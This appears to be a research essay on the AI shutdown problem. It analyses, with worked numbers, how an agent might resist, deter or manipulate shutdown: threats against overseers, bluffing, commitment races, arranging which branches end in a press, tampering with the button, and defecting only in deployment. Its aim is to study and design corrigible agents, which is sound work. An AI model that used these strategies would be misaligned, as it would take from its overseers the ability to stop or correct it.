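Overseers could make threats of this kind. Suppose a hospital manager tells the stockroom agent that she will shut it down unless it also monitors the staff's private messages. She needs the agent the next morning, so she would lose by shutting it down. The argument for refusing blackmail applies here, because she has no reason to make such demands if she knows that the agent ignores them.

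A press because the agent keeps sending the wrong drugs to the wards is different, because the agent's refusal to give in can't make it pointless. The manager wants the agent to stop, and the press achieves that however the agent would have answered a demand. In a comment on *Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong 2013), Yudkowsky asks whether the blackmailer would bother if the target simply ignored such threats, and this test separates the two cases. The manager would not bother to threaten an agent that ignored demands about private messages, but she would still want to stop one that sent out the wrong drugs.

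The agent could still deter this second kind of press by making the fight too damaging for the hospital. The probabilities in the example might arise if the agent has a minor fault on 25 occasions in 100 and a serious fault on another 5. If the agent keeps running, the hospital loses 10 from a minor fault and 100 from a serious one. The hospital loses nothing by stopping an accepter, so the overseers press on all 30 occasions. It loses 30 in the fight to stop a resister, so they press only for the 5 serious faults. If it lost less than 10 in a fight, they would press for every fault. Resisting would then be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64, and accepting would be better.

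In this version, the agent makes the threat. Armstrong offers a possible definition of blackmail, in which the blackmailer precommits to an act unless the target does what the blackmailer wants. The act is against the blackmailer's own interest if the target is never going to comply, and the target would prefer that the blackmailer had not precommitted. The stockroom agent's policy fits this definition, because the agent would lose by fighting overseers who were going to press anyway, and the overseers would rather it had no such policy. If refusing blackmail is a good policy for an AI, the same argument gives overseers a reason to press despite the threat.

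Armstrong himself was not satisfied with the definition because it also fits ordinary bargaining. Suppose he owns an object worth £9 to him and commits to refusing any offer of £10 or less. He would rather sell for £9.50 than not sell, and the buyer would prefer that he had made no commitment, but nobody would call this blackmail. He wanted a decision theory that resisted blackmail and could still negotiate, but he couldn't find a formal difference between blackmail and negotiation.

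One reader suggested distinguishing threats from offers by comparing each with what would have happened if nobody had opened negotiations. A threat leaves its target worse off than that whether the target gives in or not, while a buyer can turn down an offer and be no worse off. Armstrong answered that people rarely agree on the starting point, especially when they have dealt with each other for a long time. An agent and its overseers could easily disagree about it too. A shutdown request looks like a threat if the starting point is an agent at work, but the agent's resistance looks like the threat if the starting point is a hospital that may switch off its own equipment. Designers who train an agent to resist threats may therefore get one that treats ordinary shutdown requests as threats.

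### Overseers who are not deterred

If overseers have already committed to pressing for every fault, the agent can't reduce the chance of a press by resisting. Resisting is then worth 64 and accepting is worth 70, so even an agent that chooses policies accepts shutdown, provided its prior includes the commitment or its policy allows for learning about it.

Deterrence also fails if overseers can't tell what the agent's policy is. Suppose they guess it correctly with probability *q*, and press the button with probability 0.05 if they think the agent would resist and 0.3 if they think it would accept. Resisting is then worth 64 + 30*q* and accepting is worth 95 − 25*q*, so resisting is better once *q* exceeds about 56%, which is only slightly better than chance. In the earlier example, overseers who offered wider access had to be right more than about 84% of the time to make acceptance worthwhile.

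*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) argues that conflict between AI and humans is especially likely to involve failures of information, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. If overseers don't realise that an agent will fight shutdown, they won't hesitate to press the button, and the agent's policy of fighting will lead to the fights it was supposed to prevent. The agent could try to avoid this by announcing its policy, which would be a threat. Thornley lists threats among the ways an agent might stop people from shutting it down.

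But an announcement might be a bluff. If overseers believe an agent will resist but it actually complies, its policy is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95, or 1 more than resisting. An agent that can bluff perfectly therefore has no reason to resist. The argument for actually resisting works only if overseers can tell a resister from a bluffer.

The most serious difficulty for the argument is that such overseers could also decline to build or release a resister. As in the earlier release example, resisting is then better only if a resister's chance of release is more than about 74% of an accepter's. Overseers who understand an agent well enough to fear it would resist will often have understood it well enough before release to choose a different agent. The argument is more convincing for an agent that becomes a resister after release, or for one that overseers release despite knowing the danger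 because a competitor would otherwise release one first.

### When both sides commit first

Overseers can take away an agent's reason to resist by committing themselves to press for every fault. The agent can take away their reason to commit by settling on resistance before they do. With the hospital's costs from the earlier example, the average results are:

| Overseers press for | Agent accepts | Agent resists |
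|---|---|---|
| Every fault | Agent 70, hospital 0 | Agent 64, hospital −9 |
| Serious faults only | Agent 95, hospital −2.5 | Agent 94, hospital −4 |

Whichever rule the overseers follow, the agent does better by accepting, so it has a reason to resist only if resisting changes their rule. If it commits to resisting first and the overseers know this, they press only for serious faults, and it gets 94. If they commit to pressing for every fault and the agent knows this, it accepts, and the hospital loses nothing. If each side makes its commitment before learning of the other's, the agent gets 64 and the hospital loses 9, the worst result in the table for each.

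Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this danger for agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. He compares it to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this, they crash. An agent goes first in such a race by committing before it learns about the other side's commitment, regardless of which commitment is made earlier. Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent may hurry to do it before it has thought carefully.

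The two sides can end up fighting over minor faults even if each acts reasonably given its beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *x* that the overseers have irrevocably committed to pressing for every fault, and that otherwise they will respond to its policy. Resisting is worth 94 − 30*x* to the agent and accepting is worth 70, so it should resist if *x* is below 0.8. Suppose also that the overseers think there is a probability *y* that the agent has irrevocably committed to resisting. They expect to lose 9*y* if they commit and 4 if they don't, since the agent will then settle on resistance. They should therefore commit if *y* is below about 0.44. If the agent puts *x* at 0.5 and the overseers put *y* at 0.3, both commit and the fight occurs.

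Having both sides choose policies updatelessly doesn't help. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that if two agents both refuse to let knowledge of each other's demands weaken their bargaining position, they are back to playing Chicken simultaneously. Updatelessness may keep an agent from making a commitment that overlooks something obvious, but each side still has a reason to be the one that doesn't adjust. DiGiovanni also warns against assuming that the other side will choose the best response to one's policy. An agent that won't adjust its policy to its overseers' policy therefore shouldn't be too confident that they will adjust theirs.

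DiGiovanni discusses a common proposal for avoiding such conflicts, which is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. Overseers could apply this to a resister by pressing on just over 25 of the 100 occasions instead of all 30. Resisting would then be slightly worse than accepting, so a responsive agent would have no reason to resist. If the agent fought anyway, the hospital would lose about 8 instead of 9. DiGiovanni objects that this works only if the other side follows the same policy or responds to it, and he sees little reason to expect that of every AI. He still thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, because aggressive demands are usually riskier than fair ones.

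More credible commitments could make matters worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that agents that can make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats. Some commitments may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine. A hospital, for example, might install an automatic shutdown system that nobody can cancel. This could persuade an agent that resistance won't deter a shutdown, but a false alarm would also start a conflict with any agent already committed to resisting.

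### Appeals and evidence after the press

Choosing a policy in advance can also make an agent harder to dissuade once it has started to resist. Suppose a pharmacist tells it that its faulty records have put patients in danger. An agent that chooses act by act can then reconsider whether to keep resisting. A policy-chooser follows the response it had already fixed for the case where the shutdown button is pressed and this message follows. Soares and Fallenstein admit that it may seem strange for an agent to refuse to condition on its own observation when selecting an action, but they say it must do so to succeed against blackmail, since an agent that reconsidered when the demand arrived would pay.

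The policy can still depend on evidence. Under it, the agent might resist a press that comes without an explanation but stop if somebody proves that the agent has a serious fault. But if the policy makes no such exception, the pharmacist's message won't cause the agent to choose a different policy. In an earlier example, the same rigidity kept an agent deferring to hospital staff despite a misleading check of the records.

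With the hospital's figures, the best policy would make an exception for the pharmacist if overseers could produce the evidence only when the agent had a serious fault. Overseers press anyway when a fault is serious, so the agent loses no deterrence by giving way. It avoids a fight on 5 occasions in 100, which raises the value of its policy from 94 to 95.

But if overseers could produce equally convincing evidence for a fraction *m* of the minor faults, they would press on those occasions as well, and the policy with the exception would be worth 95 − 25*m*. This is better than never giving way only if *m* is below 0.04. Staff can plead with the agent on any occasion, so *m* is 1 for pleas, and giving way to them is worth 70, the same as accepting every request. The agent would therefore ignore even a sincere plea about a serious fault if nothing distinguished it from the pleas staff could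 make about minor ones.

An agent that would lose more from a conflict has more reason to give way when shown the evidence. If a conflict were worth −300 to it instead of −20, a policy of never giving way would be worth 80. The agent would then do better to give way when shown the evidence, as long as overseers could produce it for fewer than 60% of the minor faults.

The agent may also learn that it was wrong about its overseers. Suppose its prior gave a 0.05 chance that they would press the shutdown button if it resisted, but after its release it finds records showing that this hospital has pressed the button for every fault, even against agents that fought. At this hospital, resisting is worth 64 and accepting is worth 70. If the agent's policy makes no exception for overseers with this history, it will fight every press and lose. A policy of giving way to such overseers would avoid these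 fights, but it would also give other hospitals a reason to build up the same history.

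## Policies that arrange which branches end in shutdown

The agents that resisted or deterred shutdown all valued running more than stopping. Designers could try to remove the difference by compensating the agent, in utility, for whatever it loses when somebody presses the button. A fixed amount wouldn't work, because the value of the lost work changes as the work goes well or badly. *Utility indifference* recalculates the compensation so that the agent always expects as much utility from a press as from no press. The agent then has no reason to make presses rarer or more common, but it may still gain by choosing which branches they happen in.

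### Paying the agent what it loses

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. A very capable AI would disable the detonator first. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so, since a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler. But it may be that nobody knows how much the AI values success.

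Armstrong's method works without that knowledge. It ties the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that comes out as 1 or 0. In worlds where the result is 1, the method adjusts the AI's utility by subtracting the average for those worlds and adding the average for worlds with the same history where the result is 0. Both groups then have the same average. Armstrong proves that the probability of a 1 doesn't affect the AI's decisions before the measurement.

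Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a shutdown button but left out the random event. Let *a* be the agent's early action, *U*<sub>N</sub> the utility function for its normal work, and *U*<sub>S</sub> one that rewards shutting down safely. Their combined function is:

- If nobody presses: *U*<sub>N</sub>
- If somebody presses: *U*<sub>S</sub> + E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

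The last term cancels what the agent expects from *U*<sub>S</sub>, so after a press it expects E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*]. That is also what it expects if nobody presses. The early action is therefore worth

P(no press) × E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] + P(press) × E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*].

So until it is settled whether anyone will press the button, the agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser of *U*<sub>N</sub> that is certain nobody will. In the first example of the shutdown problem, an agent expected a utility of 90 if it left the button alone and about 98 if it disabled it. The indifferent agent considers only the value of its work when nobody presses the button, which is 100 if the button is intact and 99 if it is disabled, so it leaves the button alone. It shuts down if someone presses the button.

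Because of this cancellation, the agent also doesn't care whether the machines it builds can be shut down. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a construction project won't accept even a tiny delay to make the machinery obey the shutdown button. This holds however large a penalty *U*<sub>S</sub> assigns to machinery that keeps running, because the correction cancels the penalty.

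### Pressing the button after bad luck

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button can still change which outcomes occur when the button is unpressed. Soares and colleagues describe a coin flip that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

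Fallenstein, who coauthored the paper, later gave an extreme example involving a lottery ticket. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100, the ticket costs 1, and there is a one in ten million chance of winning 1,000,000. The prize is worth 0.1 on average, less than the ticket costs. But the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent rates the plan at 1,000,099 and gives up work worth 100 for an almost certain shutdown.

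This agent has an accepting policy, since it obeys every press of the button, but it has decided in advance which branches contain a press. An agent that cannot reach the button could still do this by getting its overseers to press it. Soares and colleagues suggest that it might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people shut it down in those cases. The stockroom agent, for instance, could send the wrong drugs to the wards whenever a delivery was short.

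The agent has the opposite incentive if the programmers tend to press the button after good luck, meaning events that *U*<sub>N</sub> rates highly. It then has a reason to change that tendency, if necessary by changing the programmers. Those could be the occasions when the programmers most need the button, because *U*<sub>N</sub> may contain mistakes.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which critics accuse of managing the news. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help where conditional reasoning fails.

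### Moving resources between branches

A contributor to an online discussion of indifference found a similar effect in a method that scores two goals separately. Suppose an AI makes paperclips by default, but a button switches its goal to staples. The method scores paperclips only across branches where the button isn't pressed and staples only across branches where it is, then weights each score by one half. These weights don't depend on how often the button is pressed, so the AI can't gain just by making one goal more likely to be in force.

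The AI first receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely. It then decides whether to press the button, and finally makes one object per unit. If its presses have nothing to do with its resources, both goals average 5.5 and so does the total. If it presses only when it has 10 units, the result is:

- Staples, with a press: 10
- Paperclips, without a press: the average of 1 to 9, which is 5
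- Total: ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5

The AI still makes 5.5 objects on average, but its score has risen because a branch with a probability of one tenth now carries half the weight. An AI that could randomise would raise the score further, to about 7.75, by pressing on only 1% of the occasions when it had 10 units. The contributor called this gerrymandering because the AI moves its resources between the two groups of branches much as a politician redraws districts.

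Armstrong replied that his own method didn't have this problem. It bases compensation on what the AI has at the time of the press. An AI with 3 units gets the value of 3 units whether it presses or not, and the same is true for any other amount, so the AI gains nothing by linking presses to resources.

The contributor then changed the example so that the AI never learns the number. It builds a sub-agent and sleeps through the rest of the game. The sub-agent receives 1 to 10 units that are useful only for paperclips. It can press a button that changes the sleeping AI's goal to staples, and it can make 42 staples without using any of the units. Suppose it presses only when it receives 5 or fewer:

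- No press, with 6 to 10 units: 8 on average
- Press: 42 staples, plus 8 in compensation for the paperclips, minus 42 for the staples, which comes to 8

The AI therefore expects 8, compared with 5.5 if the sub-agent never presses. If the sub-agent pressed on everything but 10, the same formula would give 10. The compensation is based on the paperclips the AI would make in the lucky branches, even though the sub-agent presses in the unlucky ones.

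Armstrong answered that the button must have a small chance of failing. The compensation then depends on what happens when the sub-agent presses but the AI's goal stays the same. If the sub-agent presses when it has 5 units or fewer, it makes 3 paperclips on average in those cases. The policy is now worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5, the same as never pressing. Any other rule for when to press also gives 5.5, because each number of units is weighted by its real probability. The chance of failure serves the same purpose as the quantum measurement in Armstrong's original proposal, and it works only if the agent can't influence it. If the agent could make the button fail exactly when its lottery ticket won, the original problem would return.

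### Bad bets

The unreliable button creates a problem of its own, because an agent built this way plans as if the button will always fail, although it nearly always works. Fallenstein imagined the agent making sure that somebody presses its button and then offering a businessperson a bet. The agent pays everything it owns if the signal gets through, and the businessperson pays ten times as much if it fails.

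Suppose the agent owns 100 and the signal fails one time in a million. The agent counts the bet as a certain gain of 1,000, but on average it loses almost 100. A contributor to the same discussion accepted that such an agent would bet at any odds against its goal ever changing.

The agent might also tamper with its own estimates. The compensation depends on what it expects each goal to achieve, so an agent that foresees a change of goal can gain by overestimating what the old goal would have achieved and underestimating what the new one will. Armstrong proposed a second layer of compensation to deal with this, but it does not address the bad bets.

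Could a better formula avoid them? *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post from 2023, proves that no agent can always satisfy the following two conditions unless its preferences go round in a circle:

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action has the higher expected utility given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

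The second condition captures the idea that an agent shouldn't give anything up to change the chance of a press. The proof uses an example in which Northland and Southland are at war. An agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits will probably surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

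| Courier goes to | Bet on | Worth if Northland wins | Worth if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the courier is going to Northland. The odds are the same for either bet, so under sane betting the agent prefers the bet on Southland, by 0.8 to 0.1. But whoever wins, sending that bet to Southland is better because it saves the fee, so under weak indifference the agent prefers to send it there. Once the courier is going to Southland, the agent prefers the bet on Northland under sane betting, and then prefers to send that bet to Northland under weak indifference. The agent has preferred each step to the one before and is back at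 the first row.

The argument still applies when a shutdown press replaces the victory and the four options are whole policies, so choosing policies does not avoid the problem. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility satisfies the first condition but breaks the second. The agent of Soares and colleagues satisfies the second but breaks the first. According to *An Impossibility Proof*, that agent would risk a million paperclips to win one by betting that nobody will press the shutdown button, even if a press is nearly certain and the bet does not affect whether it happens.

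The first condition is not clearly desirable. One reader imagined an AI that could improve human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the button is almost certain not to be pressed either way and the virus works faster, sane betting leads the AI to choose the virus. The proof does not rule out an agent that breaks one of the conditions in a limited and harmless way. It also requires a definite preference at every step, so an agent with no preference between two of the options would not have the circular preferences the proof describes.

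### Trammelling

Such an agent has incomplete preferences. It neither prefers one option nor values the two exactly equally, so a small improvement to one of them doesn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley has proposed building agents whose preferences between being shut down sooner and later are incomplete in this way.

Wentworth explains in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* why shutdown seems to call for such gaps. Suppose the stockroom agent should work to get a full delivery instead of a short one, but should never give anything up to exchange shutdown for running with either delivery. As in Thornley's Second Theorem, it can't value shutdown exactly as much as each of them, so it must have a gap.

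An agent with a gap between two outcomes can still compare policies that contain both. Suppose there are 100 equally likely branches, half with a full delivery and half with a short one. If the agent didn't interfere, the staff would press the button in 30 branches, 15 after full deliveries and 15 after short ones. The agent could prevent the 15 presses after full deliveries and cause 15 more after short ones.

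| Policy | Running, full delivery | Running, short delivery | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Arrange the presses | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The second policy contains as many shutdowns as the first. The only difference is that it replaces 15 short deliveries with full ones, which the agent prefers. If *F*, *S* and *D* are the values of a full delivery, a short delivery and shutdown, arranging the presses gains 0.15 × (*F* − *S*). *D* cancels out, so the agent doesn't need to know how shutdown compares with running. The staff have still lost control of the button, because it fails in 15 branches where they wanted a shutdown and stops the agent in 15 where they didn't.

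Wentworth and David Lorell first made the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using an example about pizza. John and David share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John blocks any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David blocks any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could agree that each will give up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. In the stockroom, shutdown takes the place of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit in advance to behaving as if it had none.

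Whether a rational agent must prefer the arranged policy depends on how it should compare gambles. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) contrast two principles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Under Stochastic Dominance, an agent is required to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent need not disprefer one gamble to another if the first is guaranteed not to bring an outcome the agent disprefers to the other's.

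The first principle, Stochastic Dominance, favours arranging the presses in the stockroom case. The second permits leaving the button alone, because in each branch either the two policies have the same result, or one leaves the agent running and the other ends in shutdown, and the agent has no preference between those. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance. They aren't writing about shutdown, but if they are right, a rational agent with these preferences would interfere with the button whenever it could do so without giving anything up.

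### Petersen's rule and the dispute over it

Sami Petersen calls the loss of such gaps *trammelling* and argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that it is limited. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly dominated earlier by another currently acceptable plan. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and need not complete its preferences to do so.

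Petersen says trammelling happens when repeated choices shrink the set of plans that the agent may pick. His example is a mule that can't compare hay with water. The mule is free to choose either, and he sees nothing wrong with its destination becoming predictable once it starts walking towards the hay. He argues that the set doesn't shrink when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. If unforeseen options turn up, some plans may drop out, but at least as many options stay open as there are groups of mutually comparable options. If all the ways of running form one group and all the ways of being shut down form another, at least one of each stays open.

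Wentworth replied that for shutdown it makes no difference whether the agent was free to choose otherwise. On his reading, the rule moves all the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks a plan in which somebody presses the button or one in which nobody does. The agent then keeps its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen answered that the freedom matters because it shows the agent doesn't mind how probability is spread over earlier and later shutdowns. He agreed that this is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and relied on the other requirements in Thornley's proposal for the rest.

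The stockroom figures suggest that Wentworth's worry is justified for the rule taken alone. Suppose the agent prefers one plan to another whenever every way of filling its gaps would favour the first plan. Arranging the presses gains 0.15 × (*F* − *S*) whatever value shutdown has, so leaving the button alone is dominated and the rule excludes it. The agent can therefore interfere with the button without ever filling its gap between running and shutdown. Thornley's earlier Caprice Rule, proposed in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, also requires an agent to avoid dominated sequences of trades. He noted there that an agent following it gains nothing from a commitment like John and David's, because the rule already shifts the probabilities.

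Thornley gave a better defence in a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Interfering with the button uses time or energy, so the agent gets less done before a shutdown. The 30 shutdowns in the second row of the table would then be slightly worse than those in the first, so the policy would bring a loss as well as a gain. Thornley wants agents trained to reject any plan that does worse than an alternative for every possible time of shutdown, and expects this to rule out resistance.

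A reader objected that an agent with idle moments might interfere without giving anything up, and that interfering might even save effort. Lying to overseers can take less effort than collecting true data, and leaving a broken button alone takes less than repairing it. An agent working on a long-term plan also loses nothing by neglecting it for an hour if an early shutdown would ruin the plan anyway. The reader also doubted that training could produce an agent that refuses a tiny loss in one group of branches when it would bring a huge gain in another, since a person who couldn't choose between two prizes would surely accept a dollar less on one for a billion dollars more on the other.

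### Which agents can arrange presses

Most of this requires only an agent that plans ahead. The agent in Soares and colleagues' model chooses one action at a time by its expected utility, and it builds the arm before the coin lands. The AI with the sub-agent writes the sub-agent's instructions before going to sleep. Neither agent needs UDT or overseers who can predict its policy, so both could do this even if the sensitivity that mattered in the earlier bargains were zero.

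UDT makes a difference once the agent has seen how the coin landed. Suppose it landed tails and the agent can still press the button. An agent that updates on this expects nothing from its normal work, and compensation recalculated at this point is also nothing, so it has no reason to press. A UDT agent that calculates the compensation from its prior, like the sleeping AI, never takes the result into account. The policy of pressing on tails is still worth 10, against 5 for never pressing, so it presses. Designers could prevent this by fixing a separate amount of compensation for each possible history in the utility function. The compensation for pressing on tails would then be zero, and every policy would be worth 5.

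Agents differ in a similar way over trammelling. When a short delivery arrives, an act-by-act chooser has no preference between carrying on and being shut down, so it won't do even a minute's work to provoke a press. It could have set up a device beforehand to provoke the press automatically, but the staff might find it. A policy-chooser can instead wait for the short delivery and provoke the press itself, because it still counts the full deliveries that the policy protects in other branches. Petersen notes that resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even against one's later preferences, is often called updatelessness in AI alignment.

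Staff who only counted presses would find nothing odd, since they would expect 30 in 100. They would have to compare the presses with the deliveries to notice that the button stopped the agent after 30 of the 50 short deliveries and none of the full ones.

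## Designs that stop an agent weighing branches against each other

The bargains, threats and arranged presses described so far all came from an agent weighing what it would lose in branches with a shutdown against what it would gain in other branches. Whether it accepted shutdown depended on the sizes of those losses and gains. Some designers would rather build acceptance into the agent's preferences or its way of choosing, so that no gain in another branch can outweigh it. Such a design has to work both for an agent that picks whole policies and for one that chooses each act separately.

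### Two subagents with a veto

One proposal from an online forum builds the agent out of two subagents that must agree on a plan. The first wants the normal work done and the second wants a safe shutdown. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utility functions, they rate a plan by

- E[*u*₁ | do(button unpressed), *observations*] and
- E[*u*₂ | do(button pressed), *observations*].

As in the formula for CDT, "do" marks an intervention. Each subagent sets the button to one state and ignores what would have caused that state. If either subagent vetoes a plan, the agent falls back on a default such as doing nothing.

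Suppose the stockroom agent is about to build some delivery robots. The two subagents might rate its plans like this:

| Plan | First subagent (button unpressed) | Second subagent (button pressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Build robots that stop when the agent does | 100 | 1 |
| Build faster robots that nobody can stop | 101 | −10 |
| Disable the button, then build stoppable robots | 99 | −10 |

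The first subagent plans as if nobody will press the button, so it has no reason to disable the button and loses nothing by agreeing that the agent will stop after a press. The second subagent vetoes the unstoppable robots, which an agent with utility indifference would not have objected to. Neither subagent would gain from an arm that presses the button after bad luck, because each treats the button's state as fixed whatever the arm does.

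The default needs care because if doing nothing were as good as a shutdown for the second subagent, it could achieve its goal by vetoing every plan.

An agent that chooses whole policies can also randomise, which weakens the veto. With the figures in the table, the agent can build unstoppable robots with a probability of up to 1 in 11 and still leave the second subagent no worse off than under the default. A first subagent with all the bargaining power could insist on the full 1 in 11. The promise to stop after a press is safer, because the first subagent gains nothing by breaking it. One reader raised the opposite worry, that a subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share, which would start a commitment race inside the agent.

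Choosing a policy also helps with a contradiction that a reader asked about. After somebody presses the button, the first subagent must plan for a world where nobody has pressed it, despite seeing evidence that somebody has. If both subagents settle the response beforehand, neither has to plan again after the press.

The agent would also make bad bets, since it plans as if the button's state had nothing to do with whether a human pressed it. The proposal's author suggested adding a third subagent with ordinary beliefs, which would care only about making money from the other two subagents' bad bets. He didn't know whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button.

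He also admitted that the design probably fails in Newcomb-like cases as CDT does, and that the fix would presumably be to intervene on every simulated instance of the button, as FDT would. Suppose overseers test a copy of the agent in a simulated hospital and press a simulated button there. The first subagent holds only the real button fixed, so it cares how the copy responds to the simulated press if release depends on that response. The subagents can then bargain again over how the agent responds to a press. If the intervention also covered the simulated button, the first subagent would have no reason to care about the response. But the agent would have to recognise every simulation of its button, perhaps including a rough prediction in an overseer's head.

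### Treating other agents' decisions as fixed

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a more general cut. An agent using LCDT ("lonely CDT") starts with a causal graph in which somebody has marked every node that is an agent's decision. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in each path from its own decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then treats those decisions as following a fixed probability distribution, whatever it does now.

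The aim is to prevent deception, which the proposal illustrates with a forgetful agent that can't tell training from deployment. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and the run ends. If it cooperates there, it gets nothing and moves on to deployment, where defecting is worth 4 and cooperating is worth 0. Suppose there is one step of each kind and the agent defects with probability *d* at both. Its policy is worth

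*d* + (1 − *d*) × 4*d* = 5*d* − 4*d*²,

which is highest when *d* is 5/8. An agent that chose this policy would get past the overseer three times in eight and might then defect in deployment. An LCDT agent always defects. It thinks nothing it does in training can affect the overseer, and defecting is better in deployment, so the overseer catches it in training.

The proposal doesn't discuss a shutdown button, but the same cut would remove several of the earlier reasons to accept or resist shutdown. Overseers are agents too, so an LCDT agent calculates as if it couldn't influence their decisions to release it or press the button. It won't accept shutdown to earn its release, and it won't resist a shutdown it can't prevent in order to deter future presses. It also sees no point in talking anyone out of pressing the button.

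LCDT removes an agent's motive to manipulate people, but the agent may still tamper with equipment, for example by cutting the button's wire, because a wire makes no decisions. In the first example of the shutdown problem, disabling the button raised the agent's expected utility from 90 to about 98. An LCDT agent treats the programmers' 10% chance of pressing the button as fixed, and it can reach the same result as long as the distribution it assumes for its later decisions has it doing useful work.

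LCDT also can't be combined with choosing a policy for several steps, because such a policy settles the agent's later decisions, which LCDT requires the agent to treat as beyond its influence. If the agent intervened on the whole policy instead of a single act, it could again plan ahead, and plan deception. But an LCDT agent has no reason to make itself choose policies, because it thinks changing its own algorithm wouldn't affect its later decisions.

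This design severely limits planning. Suppose the stockroom agent could spend 1 unit of effort on a note that would raise its chance of handling tomorrow's delivery correctly from 50% to 100%, and that a correct delivery is worth 20. An ordinary planner would value the note at 10, but an LCDT agent would value it at 0 because its model treats tomorrow's decision as already fixed. By the proposal's own account, the agent couldn't even ask a human to open a door. The main use proposed for such agents is simulating other systems, which doesn't require them to influence anybody.

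Relaxing the cut doesn't help much. In a variant where the agent's influence can pass through even one other decision before the link breaks, the agent modifies itself and deceives in several of the test problems. All of this also depends on how the graph is marked. If the agent models a human as a mechanism with no part that counts as an agent, it is free to deceive that human.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

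*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving the agent *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). A *trajectory* is roughly a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Under POST, the agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. For example, an agent that wants paperclips would prefer a long life with ten paperclips to an equally long one with nine, but would have no preference between either of these and a short life with one.

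Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Researchers can therefore train and test for POST without settling whether the agent wants anything in the ordinary sense.

Real choices rarely fix how long an agent will run. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a rule for uncertain cases called Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as follows. If X and Y leave the same lengths possible, the agent chooses X whenever

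Σ *u*(X | *l*) > Σ *u*(Y | *l*),

where the sums run over those lengths and *u*(X | *l*) is the value of X given that the agent's life has length *l*. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so making a long life more likely adds nothing to an option's score.

The later text of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrates the difference with an agent drafting a speech for a mayor. The agent has a 60% chance of being shut down early, when its draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later, when its draft would score 9. It could spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but its draft would then score 3 at the early shutdown or 8 at the later one.

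| Option | Expected score | Score under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Change them | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

An ordinary maximiser pays to run longer, while an agent that follows Neutrality+ doesn't.

### Neutrality over whole policies

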